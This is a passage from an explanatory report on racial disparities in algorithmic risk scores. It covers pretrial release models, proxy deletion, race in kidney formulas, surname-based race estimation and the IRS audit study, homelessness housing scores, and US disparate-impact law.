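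Pope and Sydnor report that the method removes proxy effects and predicts more accurately than dropping the contentious features. The accuracy gain is not very surprising, since dropping useful features reduces accuracy. The method still loses whatever accuracy race itself would add.

Whether it should give that up depends on what c measures. In the invented county, everyone had the same risk of a psychiatric crisis, but the hospital recorded fewer of group B's crises. Pope and Sydnor's method would predict a 26 percent risk for everyone there, which removes the gap, because c captured only the difference in record-keeping. But if group B's members were at greater risk than their features suggested, perhaps because their earlier illnesses never reached the records, c would measure real need, and ignoring it would leave them with fewer places. The regression looks much the same in both cases,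 so a developer needs outside evidence to tell them apart.

### The New York test

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, compared the remedies on 264,379 criminal cases in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. The defendants were Black or white men released before trial, and 76 percent were Black. The models predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date; 16 percent of Black defendants and 10 percent of white defendants did.

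The models used 11 features similar to those in a widely used pretrial tool, including age, current charge, past convictions and past missed court dates. One example is a 30-year-old man on a drug charge who has missed one court date and was arrested in a county with an average income of $80,000. With the published weights, a model that includes race estimates his risk at about 13 percent if he is white and 16 percent if he is Black. Pope and Sydnor's method estimates it at about 15 percent in either case.

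Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. The release rates below follow from their results and the size of each group:

| Model | Black share of those released | White defendants released | Black defendants released | Missed court, of those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 63.6% | 75% | 42% | 8.35% |
| Deletes race only | 69.5% | 63% | 46% | 8.38% |
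| Estimates with race, scores without it | 70.4% | 61% | 46% | 8.40% |
| Applies white defendants' weights to everyone | 70.3% | 61% | 46% | 8.42% |

Deleting race cut the gap in release rates from about 33 percentage points to 17. Estimating the model with race and then ignoring race in the predictions cut the gap to 15. Yang and Dobbie calculate that, across the city, the second method would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years than deleting race alone, with 76 more missed court appearances. They call the reduction in detention substantial, but within their sample it is about 1,200 of 200,499 Black defendants. If the city released 90 percent of defendants, the two methods would give almost the same result.

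The losses in accuracy are tiny partly because the models were not very accurate to begin with, so a more accurate model could lose more. Even with race included, these models explained only 4.5 percent of the variation in who missed court.

Yang and Dobbie did not test a model without correlated features, because all 11 features correlated with race and deleting them would have left nothing. A model with no features could only choose defendants at random. If the city released half of the defendants that way, release rates would be equal across races, but about 15 percent of those released would miss court instead of 8.4 percent.

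The last model in the table estimates the weights from white defendants only. Yang and Dobbie suggest it for cases where biased policing has distorted Black defendants' records. The weights changed a great deal. Ten extra years of age lowered the predicted risk by 1.2 points instead of 2.6, and a property charge raised it instead of lowering it. When the models predicted a new arrest instead of a missed court date, 7,600 more Black defendants were released under this version than under the model that only deleted race, compared with 3,300 more under Pope and Sydnor's method. But with 70 percent of defendants released, the Black share was slightly lower than under the model that only deleted race.

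It also corrects only half of the problem it is meant to solve. If the police arrest Black men more readily, a Black defendant's file will contain extra arrests, and the model will still give each one the same weight as a white defendant's arrest. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that neither of their methods fixes errors in the features and say they know of no systematic way to do so.

### When deleting a feature backfires

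*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) says that deleting proxies is nevertheless popular and that policymakers may come to expect it. The paper also says that deleting only the protected attribute is ineffective because other features encode it. That claim is too strong for New York, where deleting race removed about half of the gap.

Deleting a correlated feature can hurt the group the deletion was meant to help if the feature is a valid sign of need. In this invented example, groups A and B each have 100 homeless clients, and a program has 60 places. In group A, 40 people have had a hospital stay and 20 have had a jail stay. In group B, the numbers are reversed. Nobody has had both. Half of the people with either record will suffer serious harm within a year, compared with a tenth of everyone else. The program serves the people with the highest predicted risk and breaks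 ties at random.

| Features in the model | Group A served | Group B served | People served who would have come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and jail stays | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Hospital stays only | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Jail stays only | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Neither | 30 | 30 | about 20 |

If an agency deleted jail stays because they are twice as common in group B, that group would lose a third of its places, although its members would be in as much danger as before. Deleting both features restores equality, but only because the program then selects people at random, and it misses a third of the people it would otherwise have protected.

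The AHA has a similar balance between jail and hospital risks. If Allegheny County removed jail records from the model because they are proxies for race, Black clients' scores would probably fall, which would lower their priority for housing. In bail decisions, where a high score leads to detention, the same deletion would tend to help Black defendants.

Deleting a feature can also make the remaining features act more strongly as proxies for race. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) simulates an outcome that depends mostly on whether two features match. They match at similar rates in the two groups (75 and 80 percent), but each feature on its own is far more common in one group. A model with both features can identify who has a match. When the researchers deleted one feature and retrained the model, it had to rely on the other, and their measure of discrimination rose from 14.0 to 24.8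 percent.

Deletion works best when a feature predicts the outcome only because it reveals race, so that b in the formula above is close to zero, and no other feature can take its place. Removing the feature then does almost no harm. A developer can check both conditions by retraining without the feature and comparing accuracy and the racial gap with those of the original model. The ACLU's auditors removed several features from Allegheny County's child welfare tool with hardly any loss of accuracy. Those features are good candidates for deletion even if the racial gap stays the same, because each one burdens families and adds little to the tool.

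Replacing a feature is often better. The lung cancer rules improved when researchers kept smoking as a criterion but counted years of smoking instead of packs.

### Letting the model use race

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue against blinding a model to race at all. They say a preference for fairness should affect how an organization uses predictions, for example by setting different cutoffs for different groups, but not how it makes them. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues extend the argument to a government that wants to regulate algorithms.

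The argument is strongest when the same feature means different things in different groups. Suppose that only the most serious illnesses in group B lead to a hospital stay, so a stay adds 20 points of risk for group B but 10 for group A. Each month of homelessness adds 2 points for everyone. A blind model has to give hospital stays a single weight, say 15. Now compare two members of group B:

| | True risk | Blind score |
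|---|---|---|
| One hospital stay, 3 months homeless | 26 | 21 |
| No hospital stay, 12 months homeless | 24 | 24 |

The blind model ranks the wrong person first. A lower cutoff for group B would not fix this, because it would apply to both people and leave their order unchanged. Pope and Sydnor's method in its basic form would not fix it either, because it also gives each feature the same weight in every group.

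Separate cutoffs instead address how many people from each group get a place. In the earlier example of two bell curves 0.2 standard deviations apart, one cutoff served about 14 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B. If the groups are the same size, the program could serve about 12 percent of each by setting group B's cutoff 0.2 standard deviations below group A's. Some members of group A would lose their places to people with lower scores. That is a loss if the scores measure need equally well in both groups, but it corrects an error if they understate group B's need. Yang and Dobbie favor this approach on statistical grounds but doubt that it is lawful, which the section on law discusses.

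Kleinberg and colleagues tested their argument on college admissions by comparing predictions of student performance from models with and without race. They found that including race could increase both equity and efficiency. A college could admit more Black students without admitting a weaker class, because it could better identify which Black applicants would succeed.

Newer studies of college grades give less reason to expect such a gain. *Predicting College Freshman GPA* (Sanchez, 2025) found that leaving out race and ethnicity introduced no notable bias and might even make predictions fairer. Sanchez works for ACT, which sells an admissions test and has an interest in showing that simple models based on its scores are fair. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) found that test scores do not underpredict the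 grades of students from less advantaged backgrounds at a group of highly selective colleges. If a score predicts the same grades whatever a student's background, knowing that background adds little to a model's predictions.

These results suggest that the benefit of using race varies from one dataset to another, but they do not refute Kleinberg and colleagues. The colleges that Friedman and colleagues studied had already selected their students, and disadvantage is not the same as race. For housing scores, a county would need to check whether a hospital stay or a month of homelessness predicts later harm equally well for Black and white clients.

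### Race in clinical formulas

Medicine has gone in the opposite direction, from using race openly to deleting it. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reported in November that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools. Adoption alone does not show whether patients are better off, but kidney medicine offers a fairly direct test because doctors can compare a formula's estimate with a direct measurement.

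The standard formula from 2009 estimated how fast the kidneys filter blood, using age, sex, race and a blood test for creatinine, a waste product. It multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose result was 18 before the multiplication would have had an estimate of about 21 and would not yet have qualified.

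In 2021, the developers of a replacement formula tested several versions against direct measurements in 4,050 people. The table gives the median error, in the same units as the threshold of 20:

| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula, without the race multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 formula, estimated without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

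The method in the middle row scores everyone as if they were not Black. It closely resembles Pope and Sydnor's method and has the largest error for Black patients. The 2021 formula spreads the error more evenly, but it errs in opposite directions for the two groups. Deleting race therefore changed how the errors were distributed between the groups and what kind of errors they were, without making the formula more accurate overall.

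The change helped Black patients who need a transplant. Since January 2023, US transplant programs have had to restore waiting time that Black candidates lost because of the old formula, and by March 2024 more than 14,300 candidates had gained an average of about two years. But an estimate of kidney function that is too low can lead a doctor to withhold a drug or reduce its dose. Lung tests involve a similar trade-off. Older standards used smaller expected lung sizes for Black patients, so dropping race classifies more of them as impaired. That can help one patient claim disability benefits but rule out surgery for another.

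Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, to the race-free kidney formula made its estimates more accurate and narrowed the difference between the groups. Once the model had a better measure of kidney function, race added less information. Homelessness agencies have no direct measurement of need to check their scores against, so they could make the same kinds of error without finding out.

### Why controlling inputs does not control outcomes

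Each kind of deletion assumes that an agency can make a model fair by choosing its inputs. Gillis, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this a fallacy in algorithmic lending (2022). Other inputs can encode the same information as race, so a regulator who checks that race is missing from the inputs cannot conclude that it has no influence on prices. Using race can also sometimes reduce disparities, so banning it may do harm.

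Gillis supports the argument with a simulation, outlined in *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing* (2023). It uses mortgage records collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, with features such as income, credit score and loan size. Gillis trains a model on 2,000 past borrowers to predict default, then examines its predictions for 2,000 new ones. Because the default rates are simulated, the exercise can show what kinds of disparity may arise but not how large they are among real lenders.

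Limiting a model to a short list of approved features does not solve the problem either. The New York models used only 11 features, of the kind courts routinely consider, and deleting race still left a 17-point gap in release rates.

Even if Gillis is right, input rules have advantages. Anyone with a list of a model's features can check whether an agency has followed the rules, while testing outcomes requires data on race. Input rules can also exclude features that are objectionable even if removing them would leave the racial disparity unchanged. For example, a mother may reasonably object to a child welfare score that counts her depression against her. But an agency that wants to narrow a disparity has to measure it before and after each change.

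### Searching among equally accurate models

A developer who measures outcomes can also build many models, keep those that are about equally accurate, and choose the one with the smallest racial gap. Fagan's proposal to compare models by their proxy power is one version of this approach. The revised Los Angeles survey resulted from a similar choice to accept slightly lower accuracy for smaller gaps.

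There are often many models to choose from that are about equally accurate. *Impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* compares models that predict long-term unemployment. They had similar accuracy but relied on different features and flagged different people as high risk. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) uses this to defend deleting protected attributes. If many models perform about equally well, some do not need the attribute, and leaving it out can reduce discrimination without reducing accuracy. This fits the New York results, where deleting race raised the share of missed court dates by only 0.03 percentage points.

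Searching for a model with a smaller racial gap can mislead a developer who tests too many models on too little data. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 3 points, and each measurement has a random error of about 1 point. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will average about 0.5 points, so the developer will seem to have removed most of the disparity. Testing the models on the same people makes the measurement errors similar, so the apparent reduction would usually be smaller. Still, the developer should measure the chosen model's gap again on people whose data were not used in the search. Allegheny County has only a few hundred housing places for single adults each year, so it might wait years for enough new cases.

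A search is also limited by the features and outcome it starts with. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara and colleagues (2024) tested common methods of reducing bias in models that predict whether students will succeed in college. The methods generally failed to eliminate racial disparities in either the predictions or their accuracy. If arrests are a poor measure of danger, two models that predict arrests equally well share that flaw, and the one with the smaller racial gap does not necessarily predict danger better. Replacing the outcome can help much more, as it did when Obermeyer and colleagues predicted illness instead of spending.

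In Allegheny County, searching for a less discriminatory version of the main model would have done little about the enrollment gap, most of which arose among clients who took Alt-AHA. Such a version would not have changed the rule about using the higher of two scores or the eligibility checks that follow.

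## How can a system be audited when nobody recorded race?

An auditor can estimate people's race from their names and addresses, or calculate the range within which a racial gap must lie. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record race, so researchers did this for about 148 million US tax returns. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

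The list of inputs would not have revealed that gap, because it never included race. A service gap is a difference in P(D = 1 | R) between groups, so calculating it requires knowing or estimating R. The consultants who reviewed the AHA before its launch could compare Black and white clients only because Allegheny County had recorded their race.

Many organizations have no record of the race of the people they score. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, explain that US lenders can collect applicants' race for mortgages but generally not for credit cards, auto loans or student loans. Health plans lack this information for most of their members, because collecting it is expensive and some people fear that their answers will be used against them.

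### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on how common a surname is in each racial group with figures on where each group lives:

P(race | surname, address) = P(surname | race) × P(address | race) × P(race) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose a taxpayer named Paul has a surname shared by 300 of every 100,000 Black people and 60 of every 100,000 other people. His neighborhood is home to 10 of every 100,000 Black people and 2 of every 100,000 others. If 12 percent of the population is Black, multiplying the surname rate, neighborhood rate and population share gives 0.003 × 0.0001 × 0.12, or 3.6 in 100 million, for Black people and 0.0006 × 0.00002 × 0.88, or about 1.1 in 100 million, for everyone else. The estimated chance that Paul is Black is 3.6/(3.6 + 1.1), or about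 77 percent. Using only his surname or only his neighborhood would give 41 percent.

Multiplying the two clues assumes that they are independent within each race, so that knowing a Black person's surname, for example, doesn't help predict where that person lives. This assumption often fails because relatives live near one another. If a large white family with Paul's surname has settled in his neighborhood, the true chance that he is Black is lower than 77 percent.

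An auditor can't determine Paul's race from the probability, even if it is correct. About 23 of every 100 people with his surname and neighborhood are not Black, so recording all 100 as Black would mislabel those 23.

### What happens when an auditor assigns everyone the likeliest race

Mislabeling tends to be related to the decision under study, which makes it a bigger problem than random errors would be. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two neighborhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The richer one has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. An auditor who knows only where applicants live labels everyone in the richer neighborhood A and everyone in the poorer one B.

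The first two lenders below come from Chen and colleagues, and the third is invented. All gaps are in percentage points in group A's favor:

| Lender's approvals | True gap | Gap using the likeliest group | Gap using probabilities as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the richer neighborhood, nobody in the poorer | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Richer: 70% of A, 80% of B. Poorer: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
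| Both neighborhoods: 80% of A, 20% of B | 60 | 24 | 10 |

For the first lender, the auditor counts 30 group B members who got loans as group A, and 30 rejected group A members as group B. Both errors widen the measured gap. The third lender treats the two groups very differently within each neighborhood, but mixing the groups together hides most of the difference.

The last column uses an alternative that Chen and colleagues propose. The auditor counts everyone in the richer neighborhood as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B, instead of assigning each applicant to one group. This gives the right answer if race doesn't affect the decision among people with the same name and address. It fails badly for the third lender, where race strongly affects decisions among neighbors.

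Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their own race. When they estimated race only from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, the method that assigns each applicant the most likely race overstated the gap between white and Black applicants, and the weighted method understated it. Assigning a race only when its probability exceeded 90 percent excluded 63 percent of applicants and tended to increase the overstatement.

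The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated borrowers' race from surnames and addresses to support a case against Ally Bank over auto loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement. Critics later cited mortgage evidence that the method exaggerates disparities. That evidence does not prove that the bureau overstated Ally's gap, because the method can also understate disparities.

### Bounds instead of a single number

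Kallus and colleagues argue that an auditor in this position should report every gap consistent with the data. The third lender approves 62 people in the richer neighborhood, which has 70 members of group A. Members of group A receive at least 32 of those approvals, because the neighborhood has only 30 other people, and at most all 62. In the poorer neighborhood, the lender approves 38 people, who could include anywhere from none to all 30 of the members of group A.

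Group A therefore received between 32 and 92 of the lender's 100 approvals, and group B received the rest. Since each group has 100 applicants, the gap could be anything from 36 points in group B's favor to 84 points in group A's. The true gap, 60 points in group A's favor, is in that range, but the auditor could not tell which group the lender favored.

In general, if a share p of the people with a given name and address belong to a group, and the lender approves a share q of the people with that name and address, the share who are both in the group and approved lies between these limits:

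max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q)

Adding up the limits over all names and addresses gives the narrowest range possible without further assumptions. The range shrinks to a single number if names and addresses reveal race perfectly, or if they determine the decision, as they do for the first lender. Data on more applicants would not narrow the range, because it still would not link each person's race to the decision.

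The ranges can be too wide to use. When Kallus and colleagues applied the method to 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race, every range included both the true gap and zero. Surnames would have helped, but the researchers had none. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race far better and the ranges were much narrower.

### How researchers measured the gap in tax audits

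Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that these bounds could not show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others. To narrow them, the researchers needed an assumption they could check.

They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black, b, from first name, surname and census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They then calculated the gap in two ways. The first was the weighted method. The second fitted a straight line to audit rates and took its slope, which is the predicted difference in audit rates between someone with b = 0 and someone with b = 1. Let Y = 1 if the IRS audited a person and B = 1 if the person is Black. In a large sample:

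weighted estimate = true gap − average Cov(Y, B | b) / Var(B)

slope estimate = true gap + average Cov(Y, b | B) / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the slope is too high, so the true gap lies between them.

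The three lenders show why the signs of the covariances matter. Their slope estimates are 250, 115 and 60 points. A gap of 250 points is impossible, but 250 is still a valid upper limit. For the second lender, the true gap of 10 falls outside the range between the two estimates, 18 and 115, because that lender favors group B within each neighborhood and the first covariance is negative.

To check the signs of the two covariances, Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters had reported their race. Both covariances were positive. They found similar results in six other states, though with fewer matches.

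For 2014, the weighted method gave an audit rate of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The slope method gave a gap of 1.34 points. Results for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar. The finding that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else is therefore well supported, provided that the covariances have the same signs nationally as they do in the states tested. Two of the eight researchers worked for the IRS and the Treasury, which gave the team unusual access to the data but limited what it could publish about how the IRS selects returns.

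### Tax credits and the choice of what to look for

Much of the gap involves the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. But Elzayn and colleagues attribute only 20 to 21 percent of the gap to Black taxpayers' higher claim rate. They attribute 70 to 73 percent to unequal audit rates between Black and other claimants, though other ways of dividing the gap put that share between 32 and 83 percent. KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers* reports that Black taxpayers made 21 percent of EITC claims but faced 43 percent of EITC audits.

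The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, so greater underpayment by Black claimants does not explain the disparity. This is comparable to a racial gap among people with equal need.

The researchers traced much of the disparity to the outcome that the IRS was pursuing, as Obermeyer and colleagues had done for health spending. Its main program for auditing EITC returns looked for credits that people should not have received, and gave less weight to unreported income. To see what difference this made, Elzayn and colleagues took claimants from nearly 72,000 randomly selected audits, in which examiners had checked almost every line of the return. They then simulated different rules for choosing 1.45 percent of claimants:

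| Who gets audited | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The racial gap reverses when the outcome changes. Black claimants more often claimed a child who did not qualify, which can happen when unmarried parents or relatives share care. By the weighted method, 27 percent of Black claimants and 16 percent of others made an error about a dependent. Most of the largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and those people were disproportionately not Black.

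The predicted outcome explains only part of the gap. A perfect detector of credit overclaims would have produced a gap of 1.1 points, compared with the actual 2.0. Prediction errors may explain some of the rest. The IRS uses birth records to check who a child's parents are, and the father's details are missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

The change would also raise audit costs nearly tenfold if the number of audits stayed the same. An EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370 to audit, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The researchers calculate that the extra unpaid tax detected would more than cover the increase, but an agency short of skilled examiners might have to do fewer audits.

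### What the IRS changed, and where things stood in 2026

In May 2023, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. That September, the IRS (2023) reported that its internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised far fewer mail audits of the EITC and similar credits, and it changed how its risk scores used information about where children live.

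The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) reviewed these efforts two years later. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) confirms that EITC audits had fallen significantly. The IRS had also introduced a new scoring model and planned or begun two pilots, one to test a machine learning model against the existing system and the other to look for false business expenses. But the agency had set no measurable goals for reducing the racial gap. It had done a preliminary analysis of the new model's choices by race and considered it too early to report the findings.

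*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), identifies a flaw in how the IRS measures the success of its audits. The IRS counts an audit as productive if it changes the tax owed, even when the only reason is that the taxpayer never replied. According to IRS officials, Black taxpayers are less likely to reply to its letters. If the agency uses these results to plan new audits, it may choose people who don't answer mail over people who owe money. GAO made six recommendations, including separate figures that exclude these cases. The IRS agreed to all six, but GAO's page still lists them as open, with status notes from January 2025.

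The IRS lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025, according to Williamson and Chen (2026) in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*. Audit collections fell by $3.5 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that the IRS had implemented one of 26 priority recommendations, which cover all of its work, since September 2025. Audits still fall mainly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers, Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*.

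Fewer EITC audits should reduce the gap in percentage points even if the IRS chooses among claimants as before. If it halved the number of audits, rates of 3.0 and 1.0 percent would become 1.5 and 0.5 percent, and Black claimants would still be three times as likely to be audited. Showing that selection has improved would require new estimates of claimants' audit rates by race, which the 2026 sources don't contain.

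### Testing a model by hiding information from it

An outside auditor who cannot see a model's code or weights may still be able to run it on altered data. The usual test replaces one feature with random values and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. A race-blind model has no race input to replace. Scrambling zip code instead would remove its racial information, but also any other information it carries, such as the distance to a clinic.

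Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, propose a more selective test. They change the other features just enough that they no longer predict race, then run the same model on the altered data without retraining it. Suppose a client at the 90th percentile of group A has spent 200 nights in shelters, and a client at the 90th percentile of group B has spent 120. The auditor would replace both values with their midpoint, 160, and do the same at every other percentile. Clients keep their rank within their group, but their group can no longer be inferred from shelter nights.

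The auditor repeats this for every feature and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Adler and colleagues call this loss race's indirect influence. If a model predicted 80 percent of outcomes correctly before the changes and 74 percent afterward, the indirect influence would be 6 percentage points.

This test needs race labels because it calculates percentiles within each racial group. Without labels, an auditor can still use the method to study a recorded feature. For example, it could show how much a housing score depends on a client's psychiatric diagnosis, including through traces of the diagnosis in medication or hospital records. It could not show whether that dependence affects Black and white clients differently. An auditor could impute race from names and addresses, but the test would then hide only what those suggest about race.

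Even with labels, the method can miss information carried by combinations of features, because it alters one feature at a time. In the earlier example, jail stays and emergency room visits were each equally common in both groups, so the method would leave both features unchanged. But far more people in group A had both, and a score could still use that difference. The test also measures lost accuracy rather than the size of a racial gap, and it covers only the model, not the eligibility checks that follow.

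### Should agencies ask people their race?

An agency that recorded race would not need most of these methods, and it would not have to ask everyone. Suppose the IRS asked a random sample of 100,000 taxpayers for their race, and all of them answered. If the true audit rates were 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap would run from about 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points. That range is narrower than the one Elzayn and colleagues obtained from 148 million returns without race.

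Privacy is the most obvious objection to asking people their race, and it also applies to estimating race. TIGTA describes how IRS researchers assign each taxpayer a probability for each of six racial and ethnic categories. Taxpayers do not choose to provide this information and cannot correct it. Werfel said that the IRS used such estimates only to study past audits and would not use them to choose whom to audit. An agency that doesn't ask about race can therefore still use it in analysis, and anyone who has names and addresses can still estimate race and misuse the results.

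Mistrust is harder to address. Williamson and Chen write that taxpayer privacy protections have eroded and that tax administration is becoming politicized. A taxpayer in 2026 could reasonably doubt a promise that only researchers would see the answer. People who fear an audit may also be the least willing to respond, which would bias the sample. An agency could check for this bias by comparing the names, addresses and audit rates of respondents with those of everyone else, but could not rule it out.

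Legal limits on collecting race vary by field, and some allow exceptions. Chen and colleagues note that a lender that cannot require applicants to state their race on a credit card application may invite them to do so voluntarily, if it explains that the answer will be used only to check compliance and will not affect the decision.

In the tax study, Treasury economists matched tax and voter records in a separate, restricted environment, left out party and voting history, and gave the other researchers only anonymized results. Asking a random sample of filers a voluntary question about race, and storing the answers the same way, would provide most of the benefit of a race box on every return at a much lower risk. This still depends on people trusting the agency to keep the files separate, so the case for it is weaker at the IRS now than at an agency with a better record on privacy.

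Homelessness agencies have less reason to estimate race because they commonly record it. Methods that estimate race from surnames and addresses also work poorly for people who have no address, and a shelter's location is weak evidence of the race of the people who sleep there. The main question is whether agencies use their records to check their own decisions.

### What a homelessness agency can measure at each stage

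Small gaps at successive stages multiply. If Black clients pass each of three stages at 90 percent of the white rate, they receive housing at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent, of the white rate. No single stage would look alarming. An agency like Allegheny County's could make these comparisons by race:

| Stage | What to compare | What a difference could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Who asks for help but never completes an assessment | People missing from all later figures |
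| Assessment | Which tool staff use, and their reason | A second chance at a high score |
| Records | Whose health, jail or shelter history is incomplete | Scores that understate need |
| Score | The share of clients above the scores that actually lead to housing | A gap that averages hide |
| Eligibility | Who meets each criterion, and who appears to but lacks proof | Problems with paperwork, as opposed to need |
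| Waiting list | Who loses a place because staff could not reach them | Unequal access to phones or shelters |
| Referral | Who gets an offer, among eligible clients with equal scores | Unequal treatment by staff or providers |
| Enrollment | Who accepts, and why others do not | Offers that suit one group better |
| The following year | Deaths, hospital stays and returns to shelters among unhoused clients with equal scores | A score that means different things for different groups |

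The agency should ask for race at first contact so it can measure the racial effect of any initial screening. The Bay Area prevention programs could not measure this. The agency should also report how many clients have no race on file, since a racial gap calculated without them could be too large or too small.

When groups are small, one year of data gives only a rough estimate of the gap between them. Allegheny County's 3.8-point enrollment gap is based on about 1,100 assessments in each group and has a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. The margin would be several times larger for a stage that only a hundred clients in each group reach, so an agency should publish counts alongside percentages and combine several years of data for the later stages.

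## What does the law say about neutral criteria with unequal effects?

Under the US Constitution, a neutral criterion that burdens one racial group more than another is lawful unless the government chose it for that purpose, which is called intentional discrimination. Some statutes also allow disparate-impact claims, which are based on a criterion's effect regardless of intent. Under the Fair Housing Act, for example, a criterion with unequal effects can be unlawful if the agency cannot justify it or could have used a less harmful one. Since 2025 the federal government has been trying to end disparate-impact claims, but a 2015 Supreme Court ruling still allows them in housing, and no agency can repeal that ruling.

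### What a disparate-impact claim has to show

Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces disparate-impact liability to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* A North Carolina power company required a high school diploma for its better-paid jobs, and new employees had to pass two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of its Black men. The company could not show that either requirement measured the ability to do the work. The Court ruled that Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, prohibited both requirements even if the company had not intended to discriminate.

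The Court extended this reasoning to housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas nonprofit argued that the state had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. But it warned that a statistical gap is not enough and the person suing must identify a policy that causes it. The nonprofit lost when the case returned to the lower court because it could not identify such a policy.

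HUD had set out a "three-part, burden-shifting test" for these claims in 2013:

1. The person suing shows that a specific practice causes, or will predictably cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

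Suppose Black clients sued Allegheny County over its housing system. The 3.8-point gap in enrollment would not be enough, because they would have to identify the practice that caused it. The disability requirement for supportive housing would be a poor choice because it comes from federal regulations, and the Court said in *Inclusive Communities* that a claim may fail if federal law leaves the agency little discretion. The chronic-homelessness criterion would also be hard to challenge, because Black clients met it at 92 percent of the white rate. In *Griggs*, Black men had diplomas at about 35 percent of the white rate.

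The rule that gives some clients the higher of two scores is a better candidate, because the county wrote it and it helped white clients more often. The county would reply that clients with thin records need a second assessment. The clients could then propose using only the Alt-AHA score for them, after adjusting it so that a 10 means the same risk on both scales. They would need evidence that this change would narrow the gap, but only 91 Black clients in the study had housing decisions that depended on an Alt-AHA score. The search for less discriminatory models, described earlier, is one way to find evidence for the third step.

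### A veterans' preference that mostly excluded women

The leading constitutional case on neutral criteria is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Helen Feeney worked for the state for 12 years and did well on several exams for better jobs. In 1971 she had the second-highest score for a post with the Board of Dental Examiners, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans, and appointed a veteran who had scored lower than she had. In 1973 she had the third-highest score on another exam, but the state ranked her behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had lower scores.

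Massachusetts law ranked every veteran who passed an exam above every nonveteran, and a veteran could use this advantage any number of times. The law covered about 60 percent of the state's public jobs. Over 98 percent of the state's veterans were men, largely because the United States had never drafted women and partly because federal rules had limited how many women could enlist.

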